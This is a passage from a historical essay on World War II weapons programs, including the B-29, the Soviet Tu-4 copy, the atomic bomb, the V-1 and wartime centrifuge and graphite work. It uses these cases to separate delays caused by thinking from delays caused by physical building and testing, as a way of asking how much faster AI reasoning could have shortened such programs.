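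The Army also ordered a second bomber, the B-32, in case the B-29 failed. NACA, the government's aeronautical research agency, predicted in 1942 that the B-32 would not succeed. The Army still ordered almost 2,000 over the next two years, and only fifteen saw combat. The Army had a correct analysis early, but it also had reason to keep a backup while the B-29's success was uncertain.

### The engine

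Each B-29 had four R-3350 engines, made by Wright Aeronautical. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, Wright began work on the engine in January 1936, almost eighteen months before the smaller engine it was modeled on passed its official test. The R-3350 first ran in 1937, but Wright then gave it little attention and concentrated on engines it was already selling. Boyne lists faults that more testing might have cured, including poor cooling, too little oil in the upper cylinders, weak gears and an uneven fuel mixture. These faults made the engine overheat and sometimes catch fire, and its many magnesium parts then burned.

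The first prototype made 22 flights between September and December 1942. Curious Droid, a popular technology site, counts 16 engine changes in that period. The second prototype had a serious engine fire on its first flight, at the end of December. It had flown for only 7 hours and 27 minutes when it took off for the ninth time on 18 February 1943, according to This Day in Aviation's *18 February 1943, 12:26 p.m., Pacific War Time*. Fire broke out in two engines and spread into the wings, and the aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed test pilot Edmund Allen, the ten others on board and twenty people on the ground.

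The official history estimates that the crash delayed the program by several months while Boeing reduced the risk of fire. The crash also killed the people who knew most about flying the B-29, which slowed the thinking as well as the testing because other engineers had to relearn what those people had known. The third prototype did not begin flying successfully until June.

Investigators blamed defective engines and Wright's poor quality control, so the design was only part of the problem. Robbins, a Boeing test pilot, supports this in *The XB-29*. In the autumn of 1943 he and his colleagues flew the first prototype for 72 hours in five and a half weeks without an engine failure, though this was a single aircraft handled by experts. Ortensie reports that engine systems directly caused 14 of the 29 B-29 crashes up to May 1944. Many of the failures came from flaws in the valve metal. Engineers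 traced others to faulty work, which they blamed on "pressure that has been brought to bear on the contractor" to deliver on time.

### How design errors turned into work in Kansas

By the end of 1943 the delays in building the aircraft had almost disappeared, but very few finished B-29s were ready for combat. They went from the factory to modification centers, where mechanics corrected faults and added equipment. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, explains that the Army used these centers for many aircraft because stopping an assembly line for every change would have reduced output too much. For the B-29, the centers also had to remove faults from an aircraft that "in a very real sense had its service testing in combat".

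Some faults kept recurring because workers fixed problems on the spot, and Boyne writes that it was hard to apply those fixes at the other plants building the same bomber. In late November 1943 there was only one B-29 for every twelve crews, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Army was also short of trained mechanics, so an unusually large share of those B-29s could not fly.

Arnold came to Kansas on 9 March 1944 and asked how many bombers could leave for India the next day. The answer was none, according to *The Battle of Kansas* (1945), an account published by the state's historical society. Boeing sent 600 workers from Wichita, and the Army flew in mechanics from a dozen states. They replaced engines and whole rudders, strengthened the structure with steel plates, and resoldered thousands of electrical connections. There were too few hangars, so most of them worked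 outdoors, sometimes in cold they could stand for only twenty minutes at a time. The last bomber left on 15 April.

A design error takes more work to fix the later somebody finds it. Suppose a fault takes a week to correct on paper and 500 hours to correct on a finished bomber. If the designers find it after a hundred bombers have been built, the repairs take 50,000 hours on top of the week they would have needed before production. That is more than eight days of work for 600 people working ten hours a day.

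The months in Kansas can therefore count as either physical or cognitive delay. Faster thinking in March 1944 would have saved very little time, because workers still had to solder each connection. But better design in 1941 or 1942 would have made some of the work unnecessary. If AI had been involved from the beginning, its effect would have depended more on why the work was needed than on what kind of work it was.

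Not all the causes were design errors. The Army changed the gun turrets after learning from combat, which took weeks, and the bad soldering was poor workmanship. Designers also may not have been able to find every design error by thinking alone. According to NASA, engineers at a government laboratory in Cleveland traced the overheating to an inconsistent fuel mixture and poor airflow, mainly through tests between May and September 1944. They used a wind tunnel that could simulate high altitude, which had opened only that year. Their main changes went into engines built after the war.

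Other remedies needed no new equipment. Slightly smaller cooling flaps let more air through the engines, and pilots learned to fly level after takeoff, gaining speed to cool the engines before climbing. Somebody could have thought of both much earlier and checked them in a few test flights.

| Delay | Months | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to fund a long-range bomber | Up to 16, before the go-ahead | Decision | Medium |
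| Building the Wichita plant | 18, mostly during design | Construction | High |
| Engine trouble before the crash | 5 | Design, after too little testing | Medium |
| Recovery from the crash | About 4 | Design, then rework | Medium |
| Changing the gun turrets | Under 2 | Decision, then rework | Low |
| Correcting finished aircraft in Kansas | About 3½ | Rework by activity, largely design by cause | High for the months, low for the class |

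The B-29's characteristic delay was rework, which resulted partly from starting production early. The early start still seems to have been worthwhile, because waiting for the first flight would have delayed the Wichita plant by fifteen months, while correcting finished aircraft took less than four. The first B-29 units went overseas four years after Boeing submitted its preliminary design, a year sooner than the Army had expected. Soviet engineers who later copied the bomber could start from an aircraft that had already been reworked.

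## What remained when the design was handed over

A country that copies a finished weapon skips most of the thinking, so the time it still needs should be close to the physical floor, the time a program would take if thinking were instant. Soviet engineers copied the atomic bomb and the B-29, and American engineers copied a British jet engine and a German flying bomb. These cases are only rough experiments, because the copiers never received all of the thinking and usually received test results as well.

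### Spies and the Soviet bomb

Soviet spies sent home an enormous amount about the American and British bomb programs. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet program, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. Ord lists the most important items:

| Date | What the Soviets learned | Spy |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the British MAUD report | John Cairncross |
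| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Several |
| March 1943 | A reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb | Possibly Klaus Fuchs |
| February 1945 | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium | Possibly Donald Maclean |
| March 1945 | Implosion could be useful | Unknown |
| September 1945 | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator | David Greenglass |
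| October 1945 | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb | Klaus Fuchs |

The list is probably incomplete. Ord also credits Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, with a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944, five months before implosion appears in the table. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on another spy, Seborer, whose exact contribution historians still do not know.

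Soviet physicists had to redo much of the work anyway. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they investigated these independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). They presumably took fewer wrong turns than the Americans had.

The Soviet program was also small until Hiroshima, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The New York Review of Books describes slow progress, with too few working cyclotrons and very little uranium. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but felt no urgency. They expanded the program immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

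The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 48 months after Hiroshima and about 46 months after Fuchs's detailed account. The Americans had taken 42 months from Roosevelt's approval to the test in New Mexico. Counting from Hiroshima, the Soviet Union took about half a year longer, even though it had the American design.

Even so, the Soviet program was faster than outsiders expected. In December 1947, American intelligence analysts doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain they could not do so before 1951, according to a history published by the CIA. The historian David Holloway calls the Soviet achievement a "remarkable feat" for such a damaged economy.

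### Uranium and the value of spying

The Soviet program's 48 months cannot be the minimum physical time for the American program, because the Americans finished in 42 months, including all their thinking time. A shortage of uranium probably explains much of the difference. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the Soviets had a couple of tonnes. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet forces found some uranium in Germany, which Kurchatov thought let the first plutonium reactor start about a year earlier. The Soviet government also put hundreds of thousands of prisoners to work in uranium mines and elsewhere.

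Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The program took 48 months after Hiroshima. By that estimate, it would have taken 60 to 72 months without spying, so the stolen information saved between a fifth and a third of that time. Kurchatov credited captured German uranium with saving a year. If that brought the bomb test forward by a full year, the uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

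The upper estimate, from the historian Richard Rhodes, looks too high. It rests mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report. But the Soviet program, with fifty people and a couple of tonnes of uranium, could not do much with a 29-month head start beyond planning and starting to build heavy water plants.

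Both estimates leave out what the Americans published. The Smyth Report described how they had separated isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, though it did not mention implosion. Its first edition also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the xenon effect that had shut down the first Hanford reactor. The Americans removed that sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and noticed the omission. Otherwise they might have discovered the problem by running a large reactor, as DuPont did.

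The Soviets knew how the American plants worked, but their plutonium reactor and gaseous diffusion plant both had problems at start-up, as Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviets. The most likely explanation is that Stalin's government gave the bomb a higher priority, which is another reason not to treat the time taken to copy a design as a purely physical limit.

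### A bomber converted to metric

Three American B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok in 1944, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union kept them all. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber within two years, according to Air Force Magazine (2009). Tupolev's own heavy bomber project was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* explains that copying was expected to give Stalin a bomber in a fraction of the time a Soviet design would need.

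Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, then measured, weighed and photographed every piece. Draftsmen worked around the clock to make thousands of drawings. Soviet mills could not roll aluminum to American thicknesses, so engineers had to work out for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. They kept the copy, the Tu-4, within 1 percent of its intended weight. The B-29 also contained alloys that Soviet industry had to learn to produce, according to Warfare History Network.

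The project's first ten months went mainly on drawings. Nuclear Companion's *Tupolev Tu-4 Production* records that the factory in Kazan received them in April 1946 and had its first aircraft by 28 February 1947, ten months later. Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023) reports that 900 factories and research institutes finished the design work within the first year. Even with a complete aircraft to measure and copy, the Soviets spent about half of the 20 months on largely cognitive work. Draftsmen and engineers working ten times as fast could have saved up to nine months, though less in practice, because people still had to dismantle the bomber and analyze its materials.

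A freer designer might also have saved some physical work by simplifying parts that Soviet factories found hard to make. Tupolev refused most changes, partly because he feared that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, would treat them as treason. He made an exception for the engine, using a Soviet one from an industry that had built American Wright engines under license for years. That spared him from copying the B-29's most troublesome part, although the Soviet engine also had fires.

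How much time copying saved depends on which milestone is compared. The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order, while the B-29 took 25 months from order to first flight. But the first B-29 was a prototype, and the first Tu-4 came from a factory already equipped for mass production. It is fairer to compare the first Tu-4, which took 20 months, with the first production B-29, which took 35.

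### Whittle's engine in Massachusetts

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had the idea for his turbojet in late 1929. The engine compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor, then leaves as a jet. According to Young (2002), in *Lighting the Flame*, the British Air Ministry refused to fund the engine, and Whittle raised his first $10,000 or so privately in late 1935. His engine nearly blew apart on its first run in April 1937. He rebuilt it three times, partly from leftovers, before the ministry agreed to support him in June 1939. An aircraft with his engine flew on 15 May 1941.

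Some of those years were spent on neither thinking nor testing. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, had the same idea much later than Whittle, but the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel funded his work generously. Von Ohain's first engine ran about a month before Whittle's, and his jet flew in August 1939, nearly 21 months before the British one. Counting Whittle's time from 1935 would therefore attribute to copying some savings that a larger budget could also have produced. Counting from June 1939 would understate the savings from copying, because the Americans also received the results of his earlier work.

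A bomber carried one of Whittle's engines to the United States on 1 October 1941, along with drawings of a more powerful version and a small team of his company's engineers, according to the aviation page *Bell P-59 Airacomet*. General Electric first tested its own version successfully on 18 April 1942, according to Mass Moments' *G.E. Engineers Test Jet Engine*. GE Aerospace's *The turbojet engine that launched the U.S., GE into the jet age* (2017) describes the flight of an American jet powered by two of the new engines on 2 October that year. The aircraft maker Bell had to produce the airframe because the British had not sent one.

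The engine, the drawings and the British engineers were not quite enough for General Electric to build a working engine of its own. The company's *History in the Making* describes an engine that almost worked after several months, but whose bearings kept burning up. Workers soon found the flaw with Whittle's help. He evidently knew something that the drawings did not show, or that nobody at General Electric had recognized in them. The jet, the P-59, never saw combat.

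### A German flying bomb in Ohio

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with an explosive warhead and a very simple jet engine. German work on the engine went back to 1928, but the air force gave the weapon high priority only in June 1942, according to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. The V-1 flew under its own power that December, and the Germans first fired it at England in June 1944.

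A month later, on 13 July, more than a ton of salvaged V-1 parts reached Wright Field in Ohio. *JB-2* (Quigg, 2014) quotes an adviser to General Eisenhower who had recommended copying the weapon and thought the job called for "a clever sheet metal worker and not an airplane designer". The engineers test-fired a copy of the engine on 1 August, less than three weeks after the parts arrived. The first launch of the American version, the JB-2, followed on 12 October. Air University counts the launch as a failure, but Quigg reports that the missile flew for forty seconds and that this satisfied the officers in charge.

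Nobody had yet captured a V-1 launch site, so the Americans devised their own launcher, which used rockets and a ramp. Only two of the first ten launches succeeded. By June 1945, 128 of 164 had succeeded, including 82 percent of those after early December. The Germans had done about as well in service, where about a fifth of their V-1s were defective. The American engineers spent three months reaching a first launch and another eight firing missiles until most of them flew. Factories had begun deliveries in January, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Republic/Ford JB-2 Loon (V-1 Buzz Bomb)*.

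The Army Air Forces started a flying bomb of American design in the same month as the V-1 copy. The missile, built by the aircraft company Northrop, crashed 400 yards from the launch point on its first powered flight in December 1944. Its two jet engines produced only half the expected thrust, so Northrop replaced them with the engine copied from the V-1. The Army considered only two of ten later flights even partly successful, and it cancelled the project in March 1946. Each Northrop missile cost $55,425, against $8,620 for the copy. The two projects offer an unusually direct comparison of a new design with a proven one, although the Army lowered the Northrop missile's priority in November 1944 and raised the copy's two months later.

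### From copying time to physical floor

The ratio in this table is the copying time divided by the original time. In the last row, the German missile counts as reliable enough to use from when the attacks on England began, and the American one from when it reached similar reliability in tests.

| Product and milestone | Original time | Copying time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | 42 months, from January 1942 | 48 months, from August 1945 | 1.1 |
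| B-29 and Tu-4, first flight | 25 months, from August 1940 | 23 months, from June 1945 | 0.9 |
| B-29 and Tu-4, first production aircraft | 35 months, from August 1940 | 20 months, from June 1945 | 0.6 |
| Jet engine, first flight | 23 months, from June 1939 | 12 months, from October 1941 | 0.5 |
| V-1 and JB-2, first powered flight | 6 months, from June 1942 | 3 months, from July 1944 | 0.5 |
| V-1 and JB-2, reliable enough to use | 24 months, from June 1942 | 11 months, from July 1944 | 0.5 |

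For a program whose tasks follow one another, the two quantities are

copying time = thinking the copier still has to do + tests the copier repeats + building

physical floor = all the tests the inventor needed + building

If building takes equally long in both countries, it cancels out, and

copying time − physical floor = thinking the copier still has to do − tests the copier avoids

The copying time equals the floor only if the two terms on the right happen to match. Other differences between the countries add errors of their own:

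| Difference from the ideal experiment | Example | Copying time, as an estimate of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers redo calculations and drawings | Ten months of drawings for the Tu-4 | Too long |
| Copiers lack unwritten skills | The bearings in General Electric's engine | Too long |
| Copiers have poorer industry or materials | The Soviet shortage of uranium | Too long |
| Copiers have richer industry | American factories making a German missile | Too short |
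| Copiers receive test results with the design | Xenon; the V-1's flight trials | Too short |
| Copiers know it can be done | Soviet expansion after Hiroshima | Too short |
| Copiers give the work a different priority | Britain's bomb; Stalin's deadline for the Tu-4 | Either |

Ord considers the feasibility of the bomb one of the most important secrets of the war, because governments that knew a bomb could be built had less reason to hesitate. A very fast thinker in 1940 would still have had to persuade a government without proof that a bomb was possible.

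These errors can cancel out by accident. The invented program described earlier takes 52 months when every task has to wait for the one before, and 35 if all the thinking is instant. A copier who received the tested weapon and the plans for its plant would need only construction, production and assembly. Those take 27 months, eight months less than the 35-month minimum, because the copier skips the trials. If the copier's builders took 27 months over the plant instead of 18, copying would take 36 months. That is close to the correct 35, but only because slow construction happened to make up for the missing trials.

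Faster minds could therefore need either less or more time than the copiers did. Tupolev's engineers took 20 months and could have finished sooner by drawing faster. Better thinkers might also find a design that needs less building or testing than the one the copiers reproduced. But someone inventing a weapon from nothing, however quickly they thought, might need longer than a copier, because they would have to run tests whose results the copier already had.

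The jet engine and the V-1 come closest to a fair test, because well-equipped American firms copied them from a working example. Each copy took about half as long as the original, partly because American industry was richer than British or German industry. Copying also spared the Americans most of the thinking and years of failed engines and test flights. Those failures had probably taken the inventors more time than the copiers spent on their remaining calculations and redesign. If so, instant thinking alone would have saved the inventors less than half of their time, unless it had also led to fewer failures.

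## Mistakes and missed ideas that enlarged the physical work

The main objection to treating physical time as fixed is that it depends on which design people build and test. With a better idea, a program can finish in less than the minimum physical time calculated for the original plan. Several wartime cases help to test this objection because somebody later found a better way. Some of those people could have worked it out from what was already known, while others needed a new measurement or a long series of trials.

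### Beams's centrifuge

A gas centrifuge works on the same principle as a cream separator, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*. Uranium gas goes into a fast-spinning cylinder, where the heavier atoms collect at the wall and the lighter uranium-235 stays nearer the middle. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so a plant needs thousands.

Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had separated chlorine isotopes by centrifuge in the mid-1930s. In 1941 the American program gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). Someone estimated that year that 22,000 centrifuges, each three feet long, could make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day for $44 million.

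Westinghouse's full-sized centrifuge vibrated so badly that its parts kept failing. Gosling calls the centrifuge "the big loser" of the November 1942 meetings that chose which methods to build. Small-scale work continued until January 1944, with better results. Reed reports in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by then engineers had run a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and pilot units had enriched uranium almost as well as theory predicted.

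Accounts differ on how reliable the centrifuges were. The Nuclear Museum describes one that used huge amounts of energy and broke down after a short run. In the history *The American Gas Centrifuge*, Waters (2003), an engineer at an enrichment company, agrees that the 11-foot machine failed, for reasons nobody determined. But Waters also reports that a 42-inch machine ran for 93 days.

Waters also gives the formula for a centrifuge's output, which Karl Cohen of Columbia University worked out. For a given gas, temperature and flow pattern, it comes down to

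output ∝ length × (speed of the rotor's wall)⁴

Doubling a rotor's length doubles its output, but so does spinning its wall only 19 percent faster. A long rotor is also harder to run, because it bends and shakes at certain critical speeds as it accelerates. The 11-foot machine had to pass through two of those speeds.

### Three small changes

In 1943 the physicist Isaak Kikoin led early Soviet work on separating isotopes by centrifuge and by diffusion, according to *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch*. A later team developed the centrifuge that eventually succeeded. It included Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, two physicists whom the Soviet Union held after the war. By the early 1950s the team had made three main changes. The rotor stood on the tip of a needle, so it had almost no friction. Loose bearings with weak damping let it settle on its own axis of balance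 instead of forcing it to spin around a fixed one. Electromagnetic fields turned it, as in an electric motor.

R. Scott Kemp, then at Princeton University's Science and Global Security program, argues that these changes solved nearly all the mechanical problems of the wartime machines. Wellerstein quotes him as saying that the solutions were "mostly invented around the turn of the twentieth century", and that all of them predated the Manhattan Project. Kemp thinks Beams had the technology he needed but never developed his preliminary design far enough.

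The comparison below uses Waters's figures for the long wartime machine and for the one Zippe built in Virginia in 1958, when the American government paid him to repeat his Soviet work. Output is in separative work units, the standard measure of how much enrichment a machine does.

| | Long wartime machine | Zippe's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor length | 11 feet 4 inches | 13 inches |
| Inside diameter | 7.2 inches | 2.92 inches |
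| Wall thickness | Half an inch | 0.032 inch |
| Drive | Steam turbine | Small electric motor, under 10 watts |
| Moving the gas | External pumps | Scoops inside the rotor |
| Output per year | 1 unit | 0.45 unit |

Zippe's rotor did almost half the work at about a tenth of the length.

Some details in Waters's history support Kemp. By the end of the 1930s the Virginia laboratory had electric drives and magnetic bearings that carried part of a rotor's weight. Harold Urey had suggested using scoops to extract the gas. The experimenters left scoops out because they would have disturbed the flow being measured, so the machine needed pumps. That was sensible for checking a theory, but it made the machine harder to use in a factory.

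Wellerstein thinks the project's organization was partly to blame. It tried many methods of enrichment but usually gave each one to a single laboratory under a single leader, so if Beams took the wrong direction, no rival group was trying another. Ord similarly blames the American and Soviet teams for settling on a basic design too quickly and making only minor adjustments after that.

### Would centrifuges have brought the bomb a year earlier?

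The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thinks centrifuges would have produced a bomb sooner. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, he recalls Edward Teller telling him that choosing gaseous diffusion over centrifuges had delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford says another six months of work would have solved the engineering problems "without question", and a bomb would have followed in the spring of 1944. He isn't neutral, since Cohen was his father-in-law and is the hero of his novel on the subject.

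The claim relies heavily on hindsight. Wartime teams in the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany all failed to build a practical centrifuge, which suggests the three changes were less obvious than they look now. The German failure adds little to this evidence because the Germans used Beams's design (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*). The Soviet group that later succeeded had about 60 experts and still needed years. Zippe recalled in History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* that people laughed at the project and that he had "no idea how to do it" when he started.

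Popp and colleagues also attribute the success of modern centrifuges to a materials program that took many years. This conflicts with Kemp less than it seems to, because Zippe's first machines needed no special materials. The machines that now enrich uranium cheaply came after decades of further development, but a wartime plant would have needed only machines like Zippe's first ones. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes what the Americans abandoned as a "still-immature technology", which fits both accounts.

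Even a perfect centrifuge would have had to be built in large numbers and housed in a factory. Oak Ridge had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945, enough for one bomb. Enriching a kilogram to weapons grade takes nearly 200 separative work units, so 70 kilograms takes about 13,000. Each of Zippe's centrifuges could do 0.45 units a year, so about 30,000 of them would have had to run for a year.

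K-25 took about 18 months from the start of its main buildings until it was working reasonably well. If Beams had solved his problems by May 1943, six months after the project turned to other methods, a centrifuge plant built at the same pace would have been ready in November 1944. With 30,000 machines, it would have taken a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, finishing in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. With 120,000, it would have taken three months, and the bomb could have come in February 1945, which is also when Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium bomb. A plant that started up in sections, or fed its product to Y-12, might have been slightly faster, but spring 1944 still looks too early for a bomb.

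People at the time were more pessimistic. According to Reed's slides, a December 1943 estimate put the output of a 30,000-machine plant at 0.4 kilograms a day by December 1945. At that rate, producing 70 kilograms would have taken until mid-1946. But the estimate assumed the old design and a late start.

Having the idea earlier would have been worth much more than an extra six months. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, Benford's own novel starts earlier, with private investors funding a prototype by Urey that works by the middle of 1941. If somebody had actually put the known parts together by then, the bomb could quite plausibly have been ready several months early, and perhaps a year early. Reasoning could have suggested the needle, the loose bearings and the electric drive, but only trials could have shown that a rotor with all three would run for months in a corrosive gas.

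The potential saving in physical effort is much clearer than the saving in time. At 10 watts each, 30,000 machines would have drawn about 300 kilowatts. Y-12 used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours from November 1943 to September 1945, an average of about 110,000 kilowatts.

### The German graphite measurement

Graphite can slow the neutrons in a reactor, but it must absorb very few of them. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in bulk and concluded that it absorbed too many. Germany relied on heavy water instead. In the usual account, which Ord follows, this was a mistake that another measurement could have corrected. Park, Herzele and Koeth reworked the calculations in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) and think Bothe was right about the graphite he had.

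Bothe and Jensen put a source of neutrons inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread, a distance called the diffusion length, L. They then calculated

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

where N is the density of carbon atoms and scattering is how readily carbon deflects neutrons. They took scattering to be 4 barns, a barn being the unit of area that physicists use for such probabilities. The modern figure is 4.93. The error made their result about a fifth too high, 9.2 thousandths of a barn instead of 7.7. But Fermi's group used almost the same wrong value, so this cannot explain why only the Americans went on with graphite.

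The main difference was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. After correction, the German graphite still absorbed nearly twice as much as the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor. Both sides were confused about the reason. In January 1941 Bothe and Fermi each burned graphite samples and found that the ash absorbed far less than expected. Leo Szilard suspected that boron was escaping as vapor, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had measured the boron in the American graphite, thought any loss would be small. Scientists did not fully understand how the boron escaped until the 1950s.

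The Americans avoided the problem by finding a better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42 two of their physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that made graphite from an unusually pure local petroleum coke. National Carbon, a larger firm, then used hotter furnaces to remove other impurities. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its manufacturers increasingly used coke made from coal.

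Better reasoning could have corrected part of the German result without a new experiment. Two measurements of carbon's scattering already existed, 4.1 and 4.8 barns, and Bothe used a figure between them in 1944. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, had found boron in the same graphite by April 1941. Combining the scattering figure with Hanle's finding would have given pure carbon an absorption of 5.0 thousandths of a barn, almost exactly the value the Americans were using. The Germans could then have concluded in 1941 that pure graphite would work. They would still have needed to obtain pure graphite, and a chlorine process for removing boron was not invented until 1947.

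Popp and colleagues agree that heavy water was the right choice, but they rely on Park and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They also date the decision to May 1940, eight months before the experiment they believe led to it. Park and colleagues date the Army's formal rejection of graphite to February 1942, when the Army knew about the boron but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany never made a determined search for better coke, so it is harder to know whether one would have succeeded. Most of the delay therefore looks physical, caused by a poor supply of material, and repeating Bothe's measurement would not have removed it.

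Heavy water was hard to obtain. The plant in occupied Norway made about 10 kilograms a month at first, and eventually 180 with an improved process. The first American heavy-water reactor needed about 6,300 kilograms, which would have taken the Norwegian plant 35 months to make at the higher rate. The Allies also repeatedly sabotaged the plant. The last large German experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kilograms.

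### Lumps instead of a mixture

Correcting the Soviet mistake about reactors took much less material. Soviet physicists had measured graphite correctly, but they considered only reactors with uranium spread evenly through the moderator, the substance that slows the neutrons. In 1940 they calculated that such a mixture would work only with enriched uranium, so it seemed that nobody could build a reactor without first solving isotope separation.

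Uranium works better in lumps than mixed evenly with graphite because uranium-238 is very likely to absorb neutrons moving at intermediate speeds. In an even mixture, a neutron keeps meeting uranium as it slows through this range. With lumps, many neutrons leave the uranium while still fast, slow down in the graphite, and meet uranium again only when they are slow enough to be useful.

Fermi and Szilard both saw the weakness of an even mixture of uranium and graphite in July 1939, and Szilard worked out a lattice of uranium spheres within days. By June 1940 the Columbia group had concluded that the most promising reactor would keep the graphite and uranium separate, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The Soviets reconsidered only in 1943, when spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and they then found the lattice almost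 immediately.

This is the clearest case of a missed idea that the researchers could have reached by reasoning alone. Once they knew a solution existed, they began looking for it without needing a new measurement first. Measurements still mattered for determining how large the lumps should be and whether the reactor would run.

The Soviets had the wrong layout for about three years but probably lost much less time than that. The German invasion pushed their program aside in 1941, and even with the correct layout they would have had far too little uranium for a graphite reactor. The Germans mostly tested uranium in layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945. The lattice brought them close to a working reactor a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

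### Enriching in stages

A single uranium plant does not have to do all the enrichment. Ord writes that the Americans realized only very late in the war that they could chain different methods together, but Reed's slides show that part of the idea came earlier. By early 1943 there was a plan for K-25 to enrich uranium to 36.6 percent and pass it to Y-12, and in February somebody proposed using 624 centrifuges to take it from there to 90 percent. Thermal diffusion was added late, at the beginning of the chain.

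Thermal diffusion separates isotopes by keeping one side of a narrow space hot and the other cold. Philip Abelson had developed a liquid version at the Naval Research Laboratory, outside the Army's project. The Army passed it over partly because people doubted it would work and partly because of rivalry between the services, according to Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)*. The Army began building its plant only in mid-1944. The plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to just 0.86 percent.

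That small step was useful because Y-12 could process only a limited number of atoms at a time. If 0.86 percent of them are uranium-235 instead of 0.7 percent, the same machines collect about 23 percent more of it. At a constant rate, an amount that would have taken six months to produce would take a little under five. The plant that did this initial enrichment cost about 1 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

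Starting the thermal diffusion plant a year earlier might have saved a few weeks. The bomb project already got some of the benefit, because the plant was feeding the other enrichment plants by the spring of 1945, and a year before that Y-12 had barely been running. Anyone who knew Abelson's results could have done the arithmetic on paper. But his measurements were essential, because uranium compounds can perform poorly in this process. German chemists had tried a gas version and abandoned it in 1941 after it separated much less than they expected.

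### Nickel on steel

K-25 needed thousands of metal cylinders, called diffusers, to hold its barriers. The uranium gas corroded most metals but not nickel, so the original plan was to make the diffusers of solid nickel. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Detroit, MI*, that would have used up the entire American nickel supply. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District, later said the project would have had to end.

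The car maker Chrysler, which had the contract for the diffusers, proposed plating steel with a thin layer of nickel instead, which would take about a thousandth as much nickel. The gas touches only the surface, so a good engineer could have estimated the saving in minutes with simple geometry. That estimate would not have shown whether the plating would be free of pores and survive the gas. Kellex and the Columbia scientists opposed the idea, but Chrysler went ahead and within two months had plating that resisted corrosion.

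The museum's account may give Chrysler too much credit, since planners facing an impossible demand for nickel would presumably have looked for an alternative. Even with the better idea, Chrysler still had to refit a factory with filtered air, drill about 50 million holes, and assemble and leak-test more than 3,500 diffusers.

### What a better idea does to the physical floor

In these cases, the physical floor limited one plan, not every plan that could have produced the weapon. In the invented program described earlier, with all seven tasks in sequence, the floor was 35 months. If a better idea cut construction of the plant from 18 months to nine, the floor would fall to 26 months. With designers working ten times as fast, the program would then take 27.7 months instead of 36.7. A mature design that copied the old kind of plant would still take 27 months, so the novelty penalty would almost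 disappear. Going from ten times normal speed to instant thinking would save only 1.7 months.

A new idea usually has to be proved, however, and that can put new trials on the critical path. It shortens the program only if

building and production time saved > testing time added

Chrysler's plating easily met this condition, because two months of development removed a shortage that no factory could have worked around. A centrifuge program begun in late 1942 might not have, since years of rotor trials could have used up all the time it saved on construction. If someone had found the idea in 1940, the trials could have run while the government was still deciding whether to build a bomb.

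The savings in material, electricity and money in these cases are also larger and better documented than the savings in time. K-25 needed a thousandth of the nickel after the design changed, but its construction time did not fall in proportion. Designs that use fewer resources save time mainly when a shortage of those resources is delaying the project, or when the money saved goes into building more capacity.

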